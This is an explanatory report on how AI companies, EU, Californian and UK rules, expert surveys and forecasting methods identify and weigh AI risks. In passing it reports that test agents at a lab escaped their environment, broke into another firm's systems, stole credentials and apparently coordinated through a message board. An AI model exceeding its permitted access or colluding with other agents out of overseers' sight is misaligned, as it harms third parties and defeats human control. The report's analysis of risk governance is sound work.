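The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers newer documents from nine companies, with evidence up to June 3, 2026, about five weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Seven outside experts graded the companies, giving Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework of their own and got a D− or an F. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so it does not independently confirm the low scores.

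The index also summarises how each company's framework deals with unknown risks:

| Company | Commitment on unknown risks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No specific search for new kinds of risk before release; staff review research, consult experts, monitor released models and investigate incidents |
| OpenAI | Adversarial testing and rewards for people who report flaws, to find unknown weaknesses in the company's systems |
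| Google DeepMind | A promise to keep assessing whether other kinds of severe risk may arise |
| Meta | Exercises before release to judge whether new capabilities could bring new risks |
| xAI | No explicit process, but an emphasis on more realistic tests |

Meta comes closest to committing to a search for unlisted dangers before anyone is exposed to them. None of these descriptions includes a timetable or a minimum level of effort, so a company could keep its promise by holding one meeting.

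The lists of known risks have improved more. Anthropic's May 2025 policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company considered it "not yet sufficiently understood", according to an earlier Future of Life Institute grading sheet. By March 2026 Anthropic had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that included harmful manipulation. Meta has added loss of control to its main risk categories, and Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover models used inside the company.

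Legislation probably explains part of this. Anthropic's compliance framework counts a risk as large-scale if it could cause more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, a definition that closely follows a California law. Its four risk categories are the four that the EU's Code of Practice makes compulsory. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it also maintains, has thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research but none for cyberattacks or manipulation. If companies add risks because the law lists them, they are likely to leave out the risks that legislators omitted.

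In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks and objected that companies identify individual risks but never estimate the total, including the risk from dangers they haven't imagined. They want companies to put a number on the chance of missing a dangerous ability, even if that number is a guess. They point out that the oil industry separates risks an organisation has formally documented from those it hasn't, and that its accident investigations try to move risks from the second group to the first.

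Collman and his co-authors think superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, so they would probably reject almost any company's estimate of the total risk as too low. But their objection to the lists does not depend on that belief. Companies whose frameworks give unlisted dangers no weight make the same mistake as the people who saw the shortened fault trees, but to a greater degree.

### How the EU Code goes beyond its fixed list

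The EU's Code of Practice is the most open-ended of the official lists. Developers of general-purpose AI models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can choose another method, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code's safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic" risks, roughly those that could do harm on a very large scale. Signatories commit to keeping those risks acceptable, according to the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

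As the Future of Life Institute summarises the Code, signatories look for risks in four ways:

1. They compile a list of systemic risks that the model could pose, taking into account what it can do, how it tends to behave and what tools or access it will have.
2. They always include weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, whatever the model.
3. They write scenarios for each risk on the list.
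4. They include open-ended tests, intended to reveal unexpected behaviour and abilities.

The compiled list has to draw on broad types of harm, which ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, describes as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. Its examples range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. A company that found its model was making many users dangerously dependent on it could not ignore the problem just because it was not one of the four compulsory risks.

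The process is weak because the company compiles the list. It could name the four compulsory risks and report that it had found no others, and a regulator who disagreed would have to explain what was missing. According to the index's summary, Anthropic's compliance framework names only those four. Companies may give regulators longer lists in private, but the open-ended search for other risks has had little visible effect on that framework so far.

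The open-ended tests protect better against omission because they can produce results nobody planned for. They still depend on someone recognising that a result is important and telling people who can act on it, which did not happen with the agents' message board at OpenAI.

### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California chose a narrower definition. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly gives two further conditions. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done something on a short list. A law firm's guide, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate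 Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), summarises the list:

- helping someone to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping its developer's control.

The definition excludes risks from information that was already public, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

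These thresholds match those in the Belfer Center's premortem about an AI-enabled terrorist attack. SB 53 would cover that scenario well, but it would miss harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used an AI tool to defraud a million people of $2,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near $1 billion. A growing number of lawsuits also allege that chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves. Each death is a separate incident, so the law would not treat even hundreds of them as a catastrophe.

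The word "foreseeable" in SB 53 could also help a company that never looked for a risk, because a company that runs no open-ended tests produces less of the evidence a court would need to judge whether the risk was foreseeable. In negligence cases, courts generally consider what a reasonable person would have foreseen, not just what the defendant did foresee. If they read SB 53 the same way, a company would have a weak defense in saying it did not foresee the risk.

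California's *SB 53* requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they incorporate national and international standards, according to the Legislature's digest. Those standards may not add many new dangers to developers' lists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose models and cover systems built for one narrow task.

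### The UK's reasonable worst case

The UK government's National Risk Register starts from emergencies instead of technologies. For each one, such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. They then score its likelihood and impact, which helps emergency planners compare very different dangers.

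The 2023 edition classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, society or national security, so AI has no worst-case scenario or score of its own. This works for many purposes, because a hospital needs much the same plan for a cyberattack whether a person or an AI model wrote the malicious code. But AI can also make a listed attack more likely, and the register will reflect this only if officials revise the estimate for that attack. A danger specific to AI, such as a system that its developer can't shut down, has no obvious place among the scored emergencies.

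Leaving out highly unlikely variations is a bigger problem if losses have a fat tail. Take the earlier illustration in which a cyberattack costs at least $10 billion and the tail index α is 1.15. An official who set aside the worst 1% of such attacks would ignore those costing more than about $550 billion. For a Pareto distribution, the share of the expected loss that comes from attacks above a cost of *K* is

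(*L* / *K*)^(α − 1)

With a minimum loss *L* of $10 billion, this comes to about 55%. By leaving out one attack in a hundred, the official would have left out more than half of the expected damage. With a thinner tail, such as α = 3, the omitted share of the damage would be less than 5%, so whether the method is reasonable depends on the kind of emergency.

The following judgments apply the three sets of rules to some invented cases:

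| Case | EU Code | SB 53 | UK register |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model to make a virus that kills 10,000 people | Covered; always on the list | Covered | Covered as an attack, whether or not it used AI |
| A company's test agents break into another firm and cause $20 million in damage | Covered in principle, unless the research exemption applies | Too small | Too small |
| AI-assisted frauds cost a million people $2,000 each | Covered if the company lists it | Not a single incident | At most a chronic risk |
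| AI slowly concentrates economic and political power in a few companies | Covered if the company lists it | Not a single incident | At most a chronic risk |

The EU Code covers the most, but it leaves companies to identify half of these cases themselves. SB 53 covers much less and gives companies much less room for interpretation.

### Harm from a company's own tests

Before July 2026, official lists covered the kinds of harm involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but they were mostly written with released models in mind. OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, tracked cybersecurity as one of its main risks. It put long-range autonomy, which means acting for long periods without supervision, in a lesser category for further research. The framework is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the break-in was far below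 that scale.

Outsiders had already described the gap, so the danger was foreseeable in general, if not in detail. In early 2025, Collman and colleagues criticised Anthropic's policy for setting standards for security and for releasing models but none for training or developing them. The *AI Safety Index* reached a similar conclusion about testing, based on evidence that predated the break-in. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testers finished their work on a model only after a period of broad use inside the company, which the index therefore considered "largely unassessed".

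California's SB 53 also covers harm from developing and using a model, as well as from releasing it. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law's threshold is also too high. An assessor looking for tests that could kill 50 people may pay little attention to smaller escapes, although those are the best warning of a larger one.

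Accounts of the EU Code differ on when companies must go through its risk process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says they must do so whenever they make major deployment decisions, such as releasing a model in the EU. ALLAI lists a large training run as another decision that requires it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes model evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include internal testing.

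But the Code cannot extend the scope of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

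The lawyers have a reasonable case on the wording. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That is a poor description of an accidental escape, even though agents that steal credentials from a working company are operating in the real world. The Commission would have a stronger case if the companies already sold a version of the models they were testing, because it could then argue that the tests were part of managing the risks of a product on the market. The case for the exemption would be strongest for a model that the developer had never released.

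If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest when a new model's abilities are least understood. Exempting research makes sense when an experiment can harm only the people running it, but much less so when agents can reach other people's computers, particularly as companies often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do.

Timing also makes enforcement harder. The EU's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins both happened shortly before then.

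### What 272 experts would put on the list

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries to find out which risks deserve the most attention. They ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025 and used 24 categories of risk, which an earlier project had distilled from 1,725 risks in 74 existing lists.

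Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in their field over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to democracy or human rights. If governments and companies took no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe above 10%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, five stayed above that level:

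- dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying (12%);
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%);
- environmental harm (12%);
- inequality and unemployment (11%);
- centralisation of power (11%).

Company frameworks cover the first two fairly well, but none of the five companies with frameworks in the *AI Safety Index* includes environmental harm, inequality or power in its main list. SB 53 would rarely cover these three either, because they tend to build up gradually. All three could qualify as risks to society under the EU Code if a company chose to include them. Taken at face value, the study suggests that official lists leave out most of the risks that will be hardest to reduce.

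The percentages themselves are hard to believe. All 24 risks stayed above 5% even with precautions. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.88³ × 0.89² × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 80%

If a single disaster caused all of the catastrophes, the chance could be as low as 12%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they say the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap, so an AI-designed biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

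How the organisers recruited experts may have raised the risk ratings. They invited 826 people directly or through referrals, and 163 of them, about 20%, completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through professional networks or volunteered. Volunteers for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than people who don't volunteer. Participants also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people who have spent years studying a risk are unlikely to think it trivial. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

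The format could have had a similar effect. Splitting a branch of a fault tree raised its share of the failures, and a separate box marked "catastrophic" may likewise lead experts to assign it a few percentage points, which would help explain why no risk fell below 5%. A small group of very worried people can also raise an average considerably. If 90 experts say 5% and ten say 70%, the mean is 11.5%, although nine out of ten put the risk at half the reference level or less.

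Saeri and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and the 10% line as a convenient reference point. They also note that AI specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. An earlier tournament produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these were for disasters that killed at least 800 million people. That threshold is far higher than a $100 billion loss, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

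The ranking may be more useful than the percentages, although different people rated each risk and some groups may have been more pessimistic than others. One question doesn't have that problem, because it let all the experts pick their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and centralisation of power came second, with 24%. Neither environmental harm nor inequality was in the top five. The case that company frameworks omit a serious risk is therefore strongest for centralisation of power. It is weaker for environmental harm, whose high score may be due more to who rated it.

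### The case for a short list

A company could reply that it leaves some risks out on purpose because testers' time is limited. In its guidance on AI risk, the US government tells organisations to set priorities. Cohere excludes autonomous and self-copying AI because it considers the research on how likely these are to cause harm too immature. A policy with three well-designed sets of tests may prevent more harm than one with 24 headings and a paragraph under each. Outsiders can also check whether a company ran a specified cyber test much more easily than whether it "continued to assess" other risks.

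This is a good argument for testing some dangers more thoroughly than others, but it doesn't justify failing to look for dangers outside the list. Even SaferAI, which criticises companies for neglecting unknown risks, gives only 5% of its marks to the search for them. A company could spend a similar share of its testing budget on that search and still concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere's reason for leaving out autonomous AI is also weak by itself, because a lack of good research makes a risk uncertain rather than small. A company that excludes a danger should at least publish its reason and say what evidence would make it reconsider. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions.

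Some risks may also be for someone other than AI companies to assess. A company can test whether a model helps people make a virus, but no test before release will show whether the industry as a whole is concentrating power. Competition authorities and legislators are better placed to watch for that. The omission is serious only if each group assumes that another is responsible, and the experts in the Delphi study gave most of the responsibility to AI developers and governments together.

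Adding more subjects to the list would have made little difference to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity and had thought about escape. An assessor who studies how a test could go wrong is more likely than one who adds another category of harm to realise that agents in separate tests might cooperate.

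## Methods for correcting forecasts

Better forecasting mainly helps correct underweighting. It cannot help with a danger that nobody asks about, and it does not make a company act on an estimate it already has. Randomised trials provide good support for some methods on ordinary political questions, but the evidence is much weaker for dangers with a chance of 1% or less.

### Training and teamwork

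The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) say in *Forecasting tournaments* that the project beat the simple average of the crowd by training forecasters, using teams and prediction markets, selecting superforecasters, and combining forecasts with better formulas.

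Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the first two years, which covered 199 questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The training in probability taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average any existing estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. These were some of the average Brier scores in the first year:

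| Arrangement | Forecasts made in a question's first week | Forecasts made in its last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Team, trained in probability | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always says 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Training that took only 45 minutes improved the first-week score of people working alone by about 9%, and over four years the overall gain ranged from 6% to 12%. Teams helped most when a question was close to ending, perhaps because members had more news to share by then.

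In the second year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. They scored 0.25 in the first week, compared with 0.46 for untrained people working alone. This gap is much larger than the effect of training, but the project had picked them for their earlier accuracy, so the comparison does not show how working in such teams would affect other forecasters.

These results are weak evidence about rare events, because mistakes about them barely change the Brier score. The 0.04 gained from training is about 250 times the expected penalty for saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1%, so a course could leave people's judgment of rare dangers unchanged, or even worsen it, and still look successful. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* reports that people can improve their calibration dramatically in a short time, and the organisation helped to develop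 a training game. But practice gives little feedback on rare events, since someone making 1% forecasts would need about 300 of them to see three events happen.

Long time horizons are another obstacle. The project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. A Norwegian defence research institute later ran a tournament with an average horizon of 521 days. Paal reports in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that the institute also found a small group of unusually accurate forecasters, but did not confirm the benefits of training and teamwork. The tournament was a poor test of those benefits because its best forecasters received no training and did not work in teams. Paal also cites earlier work by Tetlock in which experts did little better than guessing on political questions more than five years ahead.

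*Long range subjective probability* reports on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, the last of which resolved in 2022. The researchers chose national borders and nuclear-weapon status because these change slowly, which gave the forecasters a "sporting chance", whereas AI changes fast. The training would probably help an AI company with questions about the next few months, such as whether a model will pass a given test, but there is little reason to rely on it for questions about 2035.

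### Combining forecasts

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament, the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants. It found weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

But a median can hide a warning. Suppose nine people put the chance of an accident at 0.1%, and a tenth, who has seen worrying test results, puts it at 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 1.1%. If the tenth person is an alarmist, the median is the better estimate. An assessor should find out why that person disagrees before choosing between the median and the mean.

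Any kind of average also tends to be too cautious when forecasters know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with a coin that could have any bias. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. That is right if both saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the chance is three-quarters, which no average of their forecasts can produce.

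Extremizing corrects a combined forecast by making it more extreme than the average of the individual forecasts. The forecast should move away from the base rate, the usual frequency of the event. Many formulas instead move it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that this can be a mistake. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the combined forecast should be higher than 30%, but these formulas would lower it.

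For rare dangers the error can be enormous. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. One way to extremize from a base rate is

combined odds = base odds × (average odds / base odds)^*a*

where *a* is 1 if the forecasters share all their evidence and higher if they do not. Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 1%, and independent evidence leads each of them to 3%. With *a* = 2, the combined forecast is about 8.7%. Squaring the odds without regard to the base rate would push the same 3% down to about 0.1%. Two people with separate reasons for concern would then produce a forecast far lower than either of theirs.

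*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that moving a combined forecast slightly towards the extremes is more likely to help than to hurt, but it measures extremeness as distance from 50%, which makes it a poor guide for rare events. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) includes the prior probability in its formula and covers cases where the combined forecast should be less extreme than the average.

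AI forecasters read many of the same test results and essays, so their evidence overlaps heavily and *a* should be close to 1. They also disagree about the base rate. Extremizing is therefore likely to add more error than it removes for most AI dangers, and a plain average or median is safer.

### Reference classes and trends

A reference class is a set of past cases similar to the one in question. The forecaster counts how often the event happened in those cases, uses that frequency (the base rate) as a first estimate, and adjusts it for whatever is different this time. In the Good Judgment Project's fourth year, trained forecasters who said they had used such comparisons were more accurate than those who didn't mention them. A mentor advised one forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* to submit the base rate first and update it later, but the forecaster says that finding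 the base rate is "often the hardest step".

With AI, much of the argument is about which cases count as similar. The concerned participants in the 2023 debate about extinction compared advanced AI to a more intelligent species, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity. Even people who agree on the kind of event can disagree about when the record begins. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has happened *s* times in *n* years, is

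(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For an AI catastrophe, which has never happened, Laplace's rule of succession gives an annual probability of 1 in 72, or 1.4%, if the count starts in 1956, when the field got its name. Counting only the past three years, on the grounds that earlier systems could not have caused a catastrophe, gives 20%. The rule works well when the record is both long and relevant, and AI has no such record.

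Narrower questions have better reference classes. An assessor can use decades of computer security records to estimate how often a company's safeguards fail or how long a stolen password goes unnoticed. An assessor could have learned from these records that isolated environments often leak, though not that test agents might cooperate.

Extending a trend is easier, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat it. It works for AI measures that change fairly smoothly, such as computing power or revenue. The forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. The length of task that models can complete grows about 35-fold in three years if it doubles every seven months, but 512-fold if it doubles every four months. The expert panel described earlier seems to have chosen the slower trend.

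Forecasters have no trend to extend for catastrophes. If they assume that next year will be like this year, they will predict no disaster every year and miss the first one. The success of simple rules in the 2022 tournament is therefore no reason to use them to forecast rare dangers. Counting lesser incidents is more promising, as long as the assessor allows for growth in the number of agents and for companies becoming more willing to report incidents.

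### Asking about very small probabilities

The form of a question can change the answer far more than arguments do. A survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten probabilities for comparison, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". The median answer was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

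The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it is unclear which mattered more. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the results, an employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that it was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters. That is plausible, but even a hundredfold effect would cover most of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The lower answer is also not necessarily better, because someone who has just read about lightning may choose a number that looks suitably small without thinking any harder about AI.

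*Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris 2023), written with the institute, describes a "Heisenberg effect" in which asking people about a danger changes their estimate of it. People usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but exaggerate it when asked to think about it. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the true chance is known. In a comment on the post, Stan Pinsent suggested asking people first for an order of magnitude (such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then for a narrower estimate, before showing them what their answers imply and letting them revise.

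Other findings support giving people a finer scale. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* reports that scales with more distinctions help improve forecasts. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, someone who believes a probability is 0.2% must write 0% or 1%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring subjective probabilities*, found that health survey respondents answered "fifty-fifty" less often when they marked a visual scale than when they wrote a number. But a linear scale is too coarse to mark 1 in 10,000, so AI surveys would need a scale on which each marked probability is one-tenth of the one before.

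In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its planned work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) ran a stricter test, using language models instead of people. It compared ways of estimating how often a model produces a particular rare output, with reference answers that came from running each model 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) times. One method did best at all three model sizes for outputs that had appeared between 50 and 200 times, or roughly 1 in 86 million to 1 in 21 million runs. The reference answers were also uncertain, with a standard error of about 14% for an output that appeared 50 times and about 50% for one that appeared four times.

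Developers might use such methods to estimate how often a model would take one specified dangerous action. That would be progress, because they could check the estimate against a count of how often the model takes that action. The chance of an accident also depends on what users ask for, what the model can access and who is monitoring it, and nobody can repeat those real-world conditions billions of times to count the accidents.

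### A worked estimate

Suppose a large bank lets AI agents manage software, data and payments. An assessor wants to know the chance that an agent will cause a serious accident there in the next year, meaning unintended damage of at least $10 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The assessor first considers the accident as a whole and says 3%, then unpacks it into routes:

| Route | Estimated chance in a year |
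|---|---|
| An agent deletes or corrupts important data | 3% |
| An agent breaks into another organisation's systems | 3% |
| An agent makes faulty payments or trades | 2% |
| An agent exposes customers' data | 2% |
| Several agents together shut down a service | 2% |
| Anything else | 2% |

If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.97² × 0.98⁴ ≈ 13%

The estimate has more than quadrupled, although the assessor has learned nothing new about the bank. Some of the increase may be justified, because the first estimate probably left out routes the assessor had not thought of. But people also write numbers like 2% when they mean "unlikely", and some routes overlap, since an agent that breaks into a system may delete data there. A longer list would inflate the total further. If the assessor never writes less than 1%, the total for 20 routes cannot fall below 18%.

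Splitting a forecast into time periods has the same problem. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that tells language models to estimate the chance of an event in each period before a deadline and then combine the estimates. An assessor who gives 1% for every month ends up with about 11% for the year.

Now suppose an insurer has records of older automated systems at 100 similar banks over ten years, or 1,000 bank-years, with 20 serious accidents. That is a base rate of 2% a year. If the true rate had been 13%, there would have been about 130. The assessor has to decide how much the records say about AI agents, which are less predictable than older software. One way is to treat the 1,000 bank-years as worth only 200, and the list of routes as worth 50:

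(200 × 2% + 50 × 13%) / 250 ≈ 4.2%

Including the base rate brings the estimate most of the way back to the original 3%. But the weights are a matter of judgment. The estimate is 2.5% if the records count in full, and 7.5% if they are treated as worth only 50 bank-years.

The assessor should also check which routes the records cover. Banks have long experience of software that loses data or makes faulty payments, but older programs did not break into other companies or work together in unplanned ways, so the lack of recorded cases is no evidence that those two routes are safe. Keeping the 2% base rate for familiar accidents and adding the assessor's own figures of 3% and 2% for the new ones gives about 7%. A reasonable answer is between 4% and 7%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the routes that only AI agents make possible. Unlike the 3% estimate, the list also shows the bank where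 a precaution would help.

### Conditional forecasts and early indicators

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event if something else happens first. An assessor can pair a distant danger with an indicator that will be known soon, and ask forecasters how likely the danger is if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't. The biologists who expected a fivefold rise in epidemic risk if AI matched top virologists made such a forecast. If the indicator occurs, the updated estimate is already on record, so forecasters can adopt it without having to admit that they changed their minds.

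An indicator is useful only if it is much more likely to appear when a disaster is coming than when it is not. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening. If a warning sign would appear in 90% of the cases that lead to the disaster and 30% of the others, seeing it raises the chance to about 2.9%. If it would appear in 85% of the others, the chance rises only to 1.06%. Many of the indicators in the 2022 tournament seem to have been closer to the second kind. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters often agreed on the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the existential risks those questions were meant to help predict.

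Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. Forecasts about AI licensing could mislead in the same way, since a government might introduce licensing only after AI had nearly caused a disaster. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. This removes the confusion, but no one can observe what would have happened under the option that wasn't chosen.

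### Scoring before the answer is known

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question about 2050 if they must wait decades for a score. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines another problem, which affects questions that can close before their deadline. The question "Will an AI agent cause a fatal accident by 2040?" can close early only if the answer is yes, so impatient forecasters care more about being right if the accident happens. If they count an early penalty twice as heavily as one at the deadline, forecasters who believe the probability is 1% minimize their expected Brier penalty by reporting almost 2%.

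Reciprocal scoring avoids both problems by rewarding forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. To test it, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one group that prizes would go to the people closest to the truth, and another that they would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group knew that a lottery would decide. The scores below show error relative to the lottery group's average, so lower is better:

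| Prize awarded for | Median error, middle estimate only | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the truth | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against the truth for people's middle estimates. It did slightly worse when the researchers included the high and low estimates, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The difference was statistically significant, and it is discouraging for anyone interested in extremes. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies, and largely agreed. The researchers think the resulting advice holds up in hindsight.

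Reciprocal scoring can also reward low effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. If all three expect the others to write zero, each does best by writing zero. They argue that one forecaster known to work hard is enough to prevent this, provided the others expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer. That condition fails for extinction caused by AI, where the concerned group and the sceptics worked for weeks and their forecasts stayed far apart. In the 2022 tournament, people who believed strongly in AI risk also overestimated others' forecasts of that risk over the long run, so they would have lost points whether or not they were right about it.

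Secret information is the biggest problem for reciprocal scoring, because a forecaster who knows something the other team does not will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But much of the important evidence about AI is confidential. If each outsider has an independent 0.1% chance of learning a confidential fact, a team of 50 will miss it about 95% of the time. An OpenAI employee who knew about the agents' message board in June 2026 and was scored against a team of outsiders would have done best by forecasting as if the board did not exist. A company could use reciprocal scoring internally if it gave both teams the same incident reports and test results, including the embarrassing ones.

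## Methods from risk management

Engineers, pilots, soldiers and doctors have developed methods for finding overlooked dangers and for getting organisations to act on known ones. Most of these methods long predate modern AI. Premortems, scenario planning, horizon scanning, red teaming and a technique for finding unsafe interactions mainly address omission. Fault trees and event trees help with underweighting, while tripwires, near-miss reports and independent investigators help with inaction. Some of these methods have been used for decades, but researchers have rarely been able to show how many accidents they prevented.

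### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article for managers. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the procedure:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each member writes down every possible reason for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness.
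4. The members take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

A premortem lets people raise doubts that could look disloyal in an ordinary meeting, because the leader tells the team to assume the plan has failed and makes explaining why part of their job. In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software for people who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent said the software would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

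The experimental evidence is thin. Klein's article cited only a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, but Collins notes that Klein described the result as a 30% gain in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

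In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and assigned them to one of five conditions. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students suggested improvements, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. But lower confidence is useful only if people were overconfident, and nobody carried out the plan to see whether it worked. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reported a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a university's response to a security breach.

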